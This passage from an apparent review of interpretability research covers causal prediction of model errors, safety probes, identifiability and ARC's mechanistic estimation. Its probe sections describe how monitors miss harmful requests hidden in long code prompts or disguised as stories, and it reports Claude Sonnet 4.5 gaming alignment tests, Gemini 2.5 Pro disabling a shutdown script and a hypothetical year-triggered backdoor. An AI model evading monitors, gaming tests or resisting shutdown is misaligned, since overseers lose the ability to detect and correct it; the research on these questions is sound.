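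Ablating these heads changed the average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point, and scores on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The sign therefore seems neither to support nor to suppress the rule in this case. Li and colleagues conclude that the reversal in the bracket task proves only that such cases exist, not that they are common. They also warn that finding no effect from an ablation is weak evidence against a mechanism, because other parts of the network may take over.

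### Predicting errors from causes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found that the best internal predictors of a model's behaviour under changed conditions were the features that caused that behaviour.

They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct on five tasks. The model had to identify who receives an object in a short story (indirect object identification), say whether a price lies between two limits (PriceTag), name the country a city is in (RAVEL), answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and obey an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter (UnlearnHP). Earlier researchers had proposed at least a partial causal description of how language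 models do each task.

In the first task, the model might read that Anna and Tom were working at the shop and that Tom decided to give a book to someone. The answer is Anna, the name that is not repeated. According to the causal description, the model first computes whether the unrepeated name came first or second, and then produces the name in that position.

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to find where the model stores the position. In an interchange intervention, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. Suppose that in the second prompt Maria and Paul are working and Maria gives something away, so the answer is Paul, the second name. If the part copied from this run into the first holds the position "second", the model should answer the first prompt with its second name, "Tom", which was not the original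 answer to either prompt.

The part they copy is usually spread across many of the numbers in an activation. Let r₁ be the model's activations on the first prompt and r₂ its activations on the second. The new activations are

r = r₁ − QᵀQr₁ + QᵀQr₂

where the matrix QᵀQ picks out the part that is supposed to hold the position. A search procedure called distributed alignment search adjusts Q over many pairs of prompts until the model gives the expected answers as often as possible. The share of pairs in which it does so is the interchange intervention accuracy.

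Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses this part of the activations to judge the model's answer to a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and copy out the part of its activations that should hold the position.
2. Insert this part into k familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check in each case whether the model now gives the name that the causal description predicts.
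4. Use the share of successes as the score for the answer to the new prompt.

If 18 out of 20 insertions succeed, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model did not compute a clear position for the new prompt, so its answer probably did not come from the method that works on familiar prompts. Unlike training a probe for correctness, computing this score requires no examples of wrong answers.

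For each task, Huang and colleagues made two kinds of change, such as rewording the prompt or adding typing errors, that lowered the model's accuracy but left the correct way to solve the task the same. Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in eight of the ten changed settings. On average its AUC, which here measures how well a method ranks correct answers above wrong ones, was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer) and with a probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt.

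| Task and condition | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence (best setting) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, familiar prompts | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.822 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| MMLU, familiar prompts | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

Counterfactual simulation succeeded most clearly on the indirect object task. When Huang and colleagues replaced common American names with the names of ancient Chinese poets, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation still separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, while the other two methods became much less useful. When they reworded the task instead, the probe's AUC fell to 0.444, which is worse than guessing.

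On MMLU, the advantage was only 0.04, and on familiar prompts counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because MMLU covers subjects as different as abstract algebra and international law. The causal description includes only the multiple-choice format the questions share, not how the model works out an answer.

Confidence became a worse predictor of errors mainly under larger changes. In one version of the country task, the prompt began with two examples of cities from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was almost as accurate as on familiar prompts, and confidence predicted its errors as well as counterfactual simulation did (AUC 0.933 and 0.932, respectively). With examples from Suriname, the model made many more mistakes, and the AUC fell to 0.739 for confidence but remained at 0.931 for counterfactual simulation.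 A developer who compared the methods only under small changes would have seen no reason to prefer counterfactual simulation, the causal method.

Some activations in earlier layers had strong causal effects on the output but did not reliably predict whether the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model easily computes these features whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

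### Many networks or many answers

Huang and colleagues write that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The sign-matching heads are a counterexample if this is meant as a general rule. Still, their results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because the two groups predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks to predict which rule each would follow when the rules gave different answers, while Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers were wrong when the correct method had not changed.

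A side effect of learning a rule can help predict which networks learned it. If learning the nesting rule tends to produce sign-matching heads, those heads will be more common in networks that learned the rule, even if they hinder it. But the presence of such a head is the same for all of a network's answers, so it cannot show which of them are wrong.

Counterfactual simulation has the opposite weakness. It detects when a model departs from its usual mechanism, but not when that mechanism is wrong for a new kind of input. A network that follows the counting rule handles "))((" in its usual way, so the method would give its answer a high score even if the nesting rule were correct.

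Neither method is easy to apply to a network that reads chest scans. Li and colleagues' approach needs many comparable networks that have already been tested on new inputs. They accept that such conditions may not hold for real-world models, and that individual heads matter less in larger ones. Huang and colleagues needed only one model, but also a causal description of the task, and their search procedure assumes that the relevant part of the activations has a simple linear form. So although their results favour causal features, they cannot replace finding a mechanism.

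### Probes when the inputs change

Developers already use internal signs to monitor language models. A probe can detect from a model's activations whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack, and it takes little extra compute because the model computes those activations anyway. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that probes are "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. Monitoring doesn't require the model to use the information that the probe detects, but the probe must keep giving the right warnings when the inputs change.

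A probe's accuracy often does not carry over to data from new sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Nearly every probe was at least 99% accurate on held-out requests from the same sources. On harmful requests from two other collections, every probe detected fewer than half of the requests in each. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B detected fewer than 1% of them.

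Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B classified 79% of one set of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers reworded the same harmless content, the figure fell to 4%. The probe had apparently learned the phrasing of harmful requests in its training data. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model's activations, did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to the training data.

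The probes may have lost less information than the drop in accuracy suggests. A probe gives each request a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold set by the developer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. A probe could therefore still rank harmful requests above harmless ones while all of its scores fall below the old threshold, in which case the developer would get no alarms until someone noticed the problem and reset the threshold.

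The same paper found that probes were more robust to changes in the model. Probes trained on a base model kept a similar AUC on two models derived from it, even though the internal direction associated with harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

When a probe fails on new inputs, the model's activations may still contain the information it was trained to detect. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios to detect deceptive answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested it on three other datasets, where its AUC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained directly on those datasets reached between 0.869 and 0.950, even when limited to the 100 directions along which the role-playing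 activations varied most. The activations still differed between deceptive and honest answers, but the original probe had learned a direction that did not reliably separate them.

Yoo and Skapars then asked a language model to describe what each direction seemed to represent and to judge whether it would apply outside role-playing. Training the probe only on the highest-rated directions raised the median score from 0.706 to 0.881, but the lowest only from 0.606 to 0.662. They did not intervene on the directions, so they do not claim that the directions caused the deceptive answers. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports a similar improvement across ten datasets, using directions that separate harmful personas from harmless ones. People can therefore make signs more robust by choosing them for what they appear to mean, without showing that the model uses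 them.

Another common change is in prompt length. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A standard linear probe missed 13.69% of these requests in short prompts, but 99.13% when the researchers hid them in very long prompts full of code.

This happens because the probe averages its scores over every token in the prompt, so a harmful request of 1,000 tokens among 900,000 tokens of code has a weight of about 1/900. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that instead averages scores within short stretches of text and takes the highest average. It missed only 3.03% of attacks in long prompts, although they had trained it on short ones. To make this improvement, they needed to know how their probe combined its scores, but not how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

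This result supports the instrumentalist, and the work has informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. But the new probe missed 42.46% of the attacks that another model had disguised as stories. A Gemini model asked to classify the text itself missed about half that share. Kramár and colleagues found that no probe design was best under every change, and that broad generalisation also required varied training data.

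A probe is itself a trained classifier, so underspecification is as much a problem for it as for the model it monitors. A developer who relies on a probe because nobody can be sure how the model will behave in new conditions still needs a reason to trust the probe in those conditions.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda announced that the Google DeepMind team had given up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the useful results in the field have come from very incomplete understanding. It recommends trying the simplest methods first and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are practical tests on today's models that stand in for a safety problem expected in future ones.

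One reason was that a prediction about sparse autoencoders turned out to be largely false. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and expected probes built from these features to generalise better to new kinds of input. Interpretable signs are therefore not automatically more robust, although Yoo and Skapars had some success selecting directions by their apparent meaning.

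The team's main example of useful partial understanding is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Researchers found a direction associated with being tested by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. More elaborate methods based on sparse autoencoders did no better.

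Subtracting a direction is an intervention, so this example does not support the claim that a sign can be useful without being a cause. The Google DeepMind team is instrumentalist in a different respect, because it judges methods by their results and doubts that anyone needs a complete account. It still wants to know what happens when researchers change something inside a model, but it no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than using black-box methods. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team found the explanation by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt. The model could not both finish its assigned maths problems and allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

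A method can succeed on a proxy task for the wrong reason, as it can on other tests. The team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly reasons about lying. It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such reasoning and fail on a model that deceived people more carefully.

The 8% figure needs similar caution, because treating it as an estimate of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves outside tests means assuming that subtracting the direction removed the model's awareness of being tested and did little else. The DeepMind team calls this a core difficulty. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but only some of them led to blackmail. The method can be useful without a full explanation of the model, but the estimate depends on a causal claim about what the intervention changed.

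## What evidence a claim about a model's internals needs

Interpretability researchers often claim that a model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses X to do Y. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide when to accept such claims. Under this proposal, researchers should first name the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it perfectly. They should then ask whether it is identifiable, meaning whether the available evidence determines a single value for it.

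### Three questions about refusal

The evidence a claim needs depends on the kind of question it answers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association (whether A tends to occur with B), intervention (whether changing A changes B), and counterfactuals (whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different). Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

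Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a language model that refuses some requests. Let h be the model's activations at one layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

At the level of association, researchers record a layer's activations h and the model's behaviour y for a set of prompts, then check whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). Suppose the model refuses 30% of all prompts but 95% of those that a probe flags from h. This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, or that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might detect violent language, which could affect h and also cause the refusal by a separate route.

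To get interventional evidence, researchers overwrite a layer's activations h with a chosen value h̃, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" means that the experimenter set the value. If refusals rise from 30% to 80%, then changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions tested. The result does not show that this layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because changes elsewhere might have the same effect. It also does not show that the intervention would work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

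A counterfactual question concerns a single event, such as which change to h would have made the model refuse a harmful prompt x₀ that it complied with. The estimand is the output for x₀ with h changed to h̃, and an answer supports a claim about that run only. The average effect of an intervention does not answer the question, because the same average can result from different effects on individual prompts. If an intervention raises refusals on 100 jailbreak prompts from 40 to 60, it may have turned 20 compliant answers into refusals, or it may have turned 40 compliant answers into refusals and 20 refusals into compliant answers.

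Joshi and colleagues argue that rerunning a neural network on the same prompt and changing only the activations in question is not enough to test a counterfactual. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and someone asks what it would have answered if its fifth-layer activations had been those it computes for "The Colosseum is in". In Pearl's method, a researcher infers the hidden factors behind the original run, makes the change, and recomputes the output with those factors held fixed. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, makes the change but does not supply a model of the hidden factors.

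This seems too strict for the narrow question about the output. If the network computes its answer without any randomness, its input and parameters determine everything it computes, and a second run keeps both the same. The missing model matters more when the question is about a concept, such as what the network would have answered if it had taken the tower to be in Rome. Answering that requires deciding which other activations would also have been different. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching in transformers gives the same answer as counterfactual reasoning.

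### Claims that go beyond their evidence

A claim can fail because its evidence comes from too low a rung. For example, people often conclude that the language model BERT represents parts of speech because trained probes can read them from it with over 97% accuracy. Joshi and colleagues cite two findings that weaken this inference. Hewitt and Liang found that probes also learned randomly assigned labels, and Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on the property.

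Even the right kind of evidence may fit several explanations. If patching a group of components changes a behaviour, researchers have found one way to control it, but another group might work equally well. Adding a direction to a model's activations may make its outputs more polite, but the direction could mix politeness with formality.

Conclusions from patching also depend on assumptions that researchers rarely state. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three: the components under study include every causal pathway, patching does not activate normally dormant circuits, and the measure of behaviour captures the property of interest. A developer who knows these assumptions can at least ask which might fail in new conditions.

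Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to estimate how often wording goes beyond evidence. In 53.5% of the claims with a valid score, the wording could be read as stronger than the method supported. A typical case was a paper that described a patching result as finding "the circuit". Some of this is only convention, and the figure falls to 47.0% when claims flagged solely for a definite article or a customary verb are excluded. Seven models agreed only moderately on the size of the gap between wording and evidence (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

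### Meaningful features in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 false alarms.

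*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in neural networks. In a version of BERT with random parameters, some activation patterns correlated with whether an input film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these weak correlations. But a probe also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance, which the number of tests cannot explain.

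Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for the same problem in sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several random versions of each model, for example by replacing every parameter with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained values. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other examples were the ones that activated the feature.

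For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also replaced each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the network's input, with fresh noise in the trained model. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring method did not produce high scores for everything.

One possible explanation is that a random network passes on structure already in its input. A rare word such as "serendipitous" can produce a distinctive pattern of activations even in an untrained network, and Llama can easily describe a feature that responds only to that word. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. Features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the random versions mostly responded to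 one or a few tokens at every depth.

The random versions of the smallest models scored lower, and other researchers found a clear difference between trained and random networks that process chess games. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score alone does not show that researchers have found something the model learned. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

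A method can do well even on an interventional test without having found the features the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, leaving the language models intact. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and probing (0.69 compared with 0.72), and slightly better for causal editing, which involves intervening on the model (0.73 compared with 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

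### Testing against random networks

The obvious control is to apply the same method to random networks with the same architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. Let T be the score of an explanation of the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on B random networks and counts the number, m, that score at least T. The p-value, which limits the chance of a false discovery, is

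p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If 7 of 100 random networks score as high, p is 8/101, or about 0.079, which is above the threshold.

With 100 random networks, the test changed the interpretation of some familiar results. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what the trained layers add.

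Researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, and from a version that kept the trained embeddings but had the rest of the network randomised. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than those on the random layers, which is evidence that training had added some geographical structure.

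Another control is to shuffle the labels, which shows how much a probe can learn when the labels are unrelated to the model's activations. Randomising one block of the network at a time tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. Researchers can also compare the finished model with partly trained versions of it. Many of these checks take little compute because they don't require retraining the model.

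Beating a random network on a probe shows that training contributed something, but not what it contributed. For example, a bracket network that follows the counting rule would easily beat a random network on a probe for the number of open brackets, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it had learned to track nesting.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a very small system can have more than one good explanation. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X. A researcher who sets B to 0 and sees the same outputs may conclude that A is the circuit, but setting A to 0 gives equally good evidence that the circuit is B. A researcher who sets each part to 0 in turn to test whether it is needed will see no change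 in the output either time, and may conclude that neither part matters.

Both circuits have one part, so preferring the smaller one does not help, but a different intervention does. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the circuit that contains only B. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit that contains only A, leaving the circuit with both parts. These interventions were easy to choose because the example has two parts and a known structure. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations.

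In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing explanations for networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in it by running the circuit alone, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with their activations. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

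Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for places that might carry it out. For example, one can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. They tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, the method that Huang and colleagues used to locate features, and found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore shows that the network responds as one algorithm predicts, but it does not rule out an incompatible algorithm.

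When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on up to four logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The XOR networks are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers. Anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales would need to explain why, but the counts from XOR networks can't be used to predict how many rival circuits a language model has.

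### Choosing between explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false.

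They choose among the remaining explanations using explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, which are properties they regard as signs of truth. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation E assigns to the data its authors used, P(x_T | E). Fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data they did not have, P(x_I | E), which may include data from changed conditions. An explanation unifies its data if it accounts for several observations together better than it accounts for each separately. They also favour explanations that follow from general laws about neural networks.

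Simplicity is another virtue of an explanation, but it again depends on the measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three measures: the number of assumptions an explanation makes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it.

They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from David Deutsch. They score each explanation E as log P(x_T | E) − k(E), where the first term measures fit and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers this score. Suppose someone explains a network that classifies bracket strings by saying that it keeps a running tally, with an allowance for occasional errors, and the network then wrongly accepts one string. Adding a special exception for that string might improve the fit by 5 bits but take 15 bits to describe, which would lower the score by 10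 bits.

The virtues give researchers better reasons for a choice than personal taste, but they do not always settle it. In the example with two copies of X, A and B are interchangeable, so researchers cannot choose between the circuit with A and the circuit with B using any preference that treats A and B alike. Fruitfulness matters most to someone who wants to rely on a network in new conditions, but nobody can measure it until they have data from those conditions.

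### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation can predict a network's outputs perfectly and still misdescribe how the network works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Suppose a network checks whether brackets are balanced by keeping a running tally. An explanation that says the network repeatedly deletes adjacent pairs "()" is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

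The false explanation is as useful as the true one for predicting answers to ordinary strings. It is less useful for strings nested much more deeply than any in training. The network may be unable to keep a tally that high, but an investigator who believed in the deletions instead of the tally would have no reason to check.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set out three requirements, which they take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that activations represent a property:

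- Information: a probe can read the property from the activations.
- Use: removing this information makes the model worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: inserting the information where it does not belong makes the model treat the input as if it had the property.

For refusal, the last requirement might mean that copying activations from a harmful request into a harmless one makes the model refuse the harmless request. Li and colleagues used attention heads to help forecast how networks form questions. Those heads would satisfy the information requirement but probably not the use requirement, since ablating them had almost no effect. These requirements are a sensible standard for saying that a model "represents" something, and they are stricter than a probe's accuracy.

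Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can work with a less precise explanation than someone who must guarantee its safety. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends partly on the person's goal, unlike its explanatory faithfulness, which is a relation between the explanation and the model.

### Whether a method that works needs a guarantee

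Many useful methods came with no proof that they had found a unique cause. For example, researchers have made models refuse requests by adding a direction to their activations, and Joshi and colleagues cite work in which concepts from a chess network helped grandmasters improve. A pragmatist may therefore see little point in asking for identifiability.

Joshi and colleagues reply that a method that succeeds on the tested cases may still fail on others. Edits to a model's factual knowledge can stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and directions that steer a model well on one set of prompts can steer it too strongly or too weakly on another. They accept that this may not matter for exploratory research. But in safety-critical uses, people need to know when a method will stop working, and they can use an identifiability result to see which assumption to check.

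One example is a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic vary separately across the pairs, a theorem guarantees that the method can recover each of them, up to their order and scale. But if every positive text is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, the method will find a feature that mixes sentiment with topic. A developer can predict that this feature will fail on a negative film review, and can collect better pairs before anyone relies on it.

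They make a similar argument against the Google DeepMind team's use of proxy tasks. Success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. This seems right, and the team itself gives an example, a lie detector that works only on models that reason openly about lying.

Joshi and colleagues say that identifiability makes such failures predictable, but their examples are failures that researchers found by testing, and they acknowledge that showing the framework can predict failures in advance remains future work. The guarantee also holds only if its assumptions are still true when people use the method. Even if a feature is uniquely identified, the model may not use it, so a claim that it does still requires an intervention.

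A user may also not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. In the example with two copies of X, someone who thinks only A matters and someone who thinks only B matters will predict the same output for every input. They disagree only about what happens if something disturbs one of the copies. A developer who wants to predict a network's behaviour in new conditions therefore needs to rule out only the rival explanations that make different predictions about those conditions.

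The pragmatist still needs to do the easier checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a method that has found nothing can also score well on a benchmark of practical usefulness, so its score needs to be compared with a suitable control. A lie detector that worked equally well on the activations of a random network would probably be responding to the wording of the text, and a user would need to know that before trusting it with a model that lies in different words.

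## How complete an explanation must be, and for which models one exists

An explanation can pass every control researchers think of and still cover only a small part of a network. Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a way to measure what is missing. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks with a commentary, treats an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of its performance. This is a prediction of the model's average score that is deduced from its structure rather than from sampled runs.

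In the bracket task, for example, someone who has established that a network follows the counting rule can deduce, without running it, that it will correctly classify only one in twenty-one random arrangements of twenty opening and twenty closing brackets.

Mechanistic estimates can also be crude. If a network has to pick one of ten positions, someone who knows nothing else about it might deduce that it is right 10% of the time. ARC judges an estimate by how close it is to the true value for a given amount of computation, so explanations can be more or less complete.

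An explanation can be complete in this sense even if no person could follow it. ARC imagines a text in a formal language that an algorithm would turn into an estimate. The text might be as long as the network's list of parameters and just as unreadable. Most interpretability researchers hope instead for a partial explanation that people can understand.

### Deduction and sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a function that takes n bits as input. Suppose a simple argument from the function's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the function returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, assuming those inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ (about 0.0001 if n is 20), because the output is known for only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and the function's structure gives no reason to expect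 the same output on the rest.

This estimate seems perverse, and it is badly wrong if the function always returns 1. By the rule of three, 100 random trials without an exception already give 95% confidence that the function returns 1 at least 97% of the time. ARC replies that a function that always returns 1 must do so for a reason. Sampling provides evidence that there is a reason but does not identify it. ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and that the estimator should return 1 only once it has that explanation.

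Deduction is most useful for events that are too rare to sample. ARC describes a developer who has a detector for catastrophic outputs and wants to know how often a model will trigger it. Suppose an analysis shows that the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions hold, and that the conditions are independent of one another on the inputs in question. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of an alarm is

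10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

The developer can roughly estimate the three separate rates from about a million samples each, while estimating the alarm rate directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. The estimates would be rough because each condition would turn up only about once. With 100 million samples per condition, or 300 million in total, each rate would typically be off by about 10% and the product by about 17%.

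The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose they share a cause that makes them occur together once in a billion inputs. The true alarm rate is then a billion times higher than the estimate, and 3 million samples would probably not reveal the problem. An explanation can therefore describe all three conditions correctly and still be too incomplete to support the estimate, if it leaves out one connection between them.

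Rare failures matter because they may not stay rare. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A developer could test the model indefinitely on inputs from earlier years and see nothing wrong.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC does not expect deduction to beat sampling in every case. It conjectures that, with the right explanation, deduction can always do at least as well for the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The statement uses the following notation:

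- M_θ is a network with architecture M and parameters θ. It takes two inputs, c and x, where c sets the question and x varies at random.
- π is an explanation of the network, whose length is at most proportional to the length of θ.
- G_M is an estimator for networks with architecture M.
- ε is the tolerance. A sampler with this tolerance runs the network 1/ε² times.

According to the principle, every architecture M has an estimator G_M, and every θ has a short explanation π, such that for every ε > 0:

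1. G_M runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is at most proportional to the sampler's running time.
2. E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
3. G_M is mechanistic.

The left side of the inequality is the estimator's average squared error over random questions c, and the right side is a sampler's. If ε is 0.01 and the network answers yes half the time, the sampler uses 10,000 runs and is typically off by half a percentage point, so the estimator has to do at least as well.

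The question c is there to prevent cheating. If the estimator only had to give one number, someone could write that number into π and meet the conditions on time and accuracy without understanding the network. With a random c, π has to contain something that helps with many different questions.

The third condition is still informal, because ARC describes "mechanistic" only as deducing an answer from structure. Its rough test is whether the estimator avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, but ARC admits that this is not entirely correct. Researchers can check the first two conditions for a particular estimator, but nobody can prove or refute the whole principle until someone makes the third condition precise.

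One of ARC's examples shows why the principle might be true. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a naive argument predicts 50%. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, π can describe the sharing and the estimator can calculate its effect. Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, with no deeper explanation. π can still identify those ten bits, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 combinations, which takes about a tenth as many runs as the sampler needs.

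A good explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a version of the principle in which a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation as the network develops. This algorithm may take about as long as training. If it took the same time, producing the network and its explanation would take twice as much computation as producing the network alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

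This version guarantees accuracy only on average, over both training runs and questions. At most 1% of training runs can produce a network whose squared error is more than 100 times the average. But, as with a theory of training, a developer can't tell from the guarantee whether their own network is one of these exceptions. ARC also doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation.

### Surprise accounting

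Someone could match a sampler's accuracy without understanding a network completely. For complete understanding, ARC uses a stricter measure called surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability 2⁻ᵏ carries k bits, so the result of a check that was equally likely to pass or fail carries one bit.

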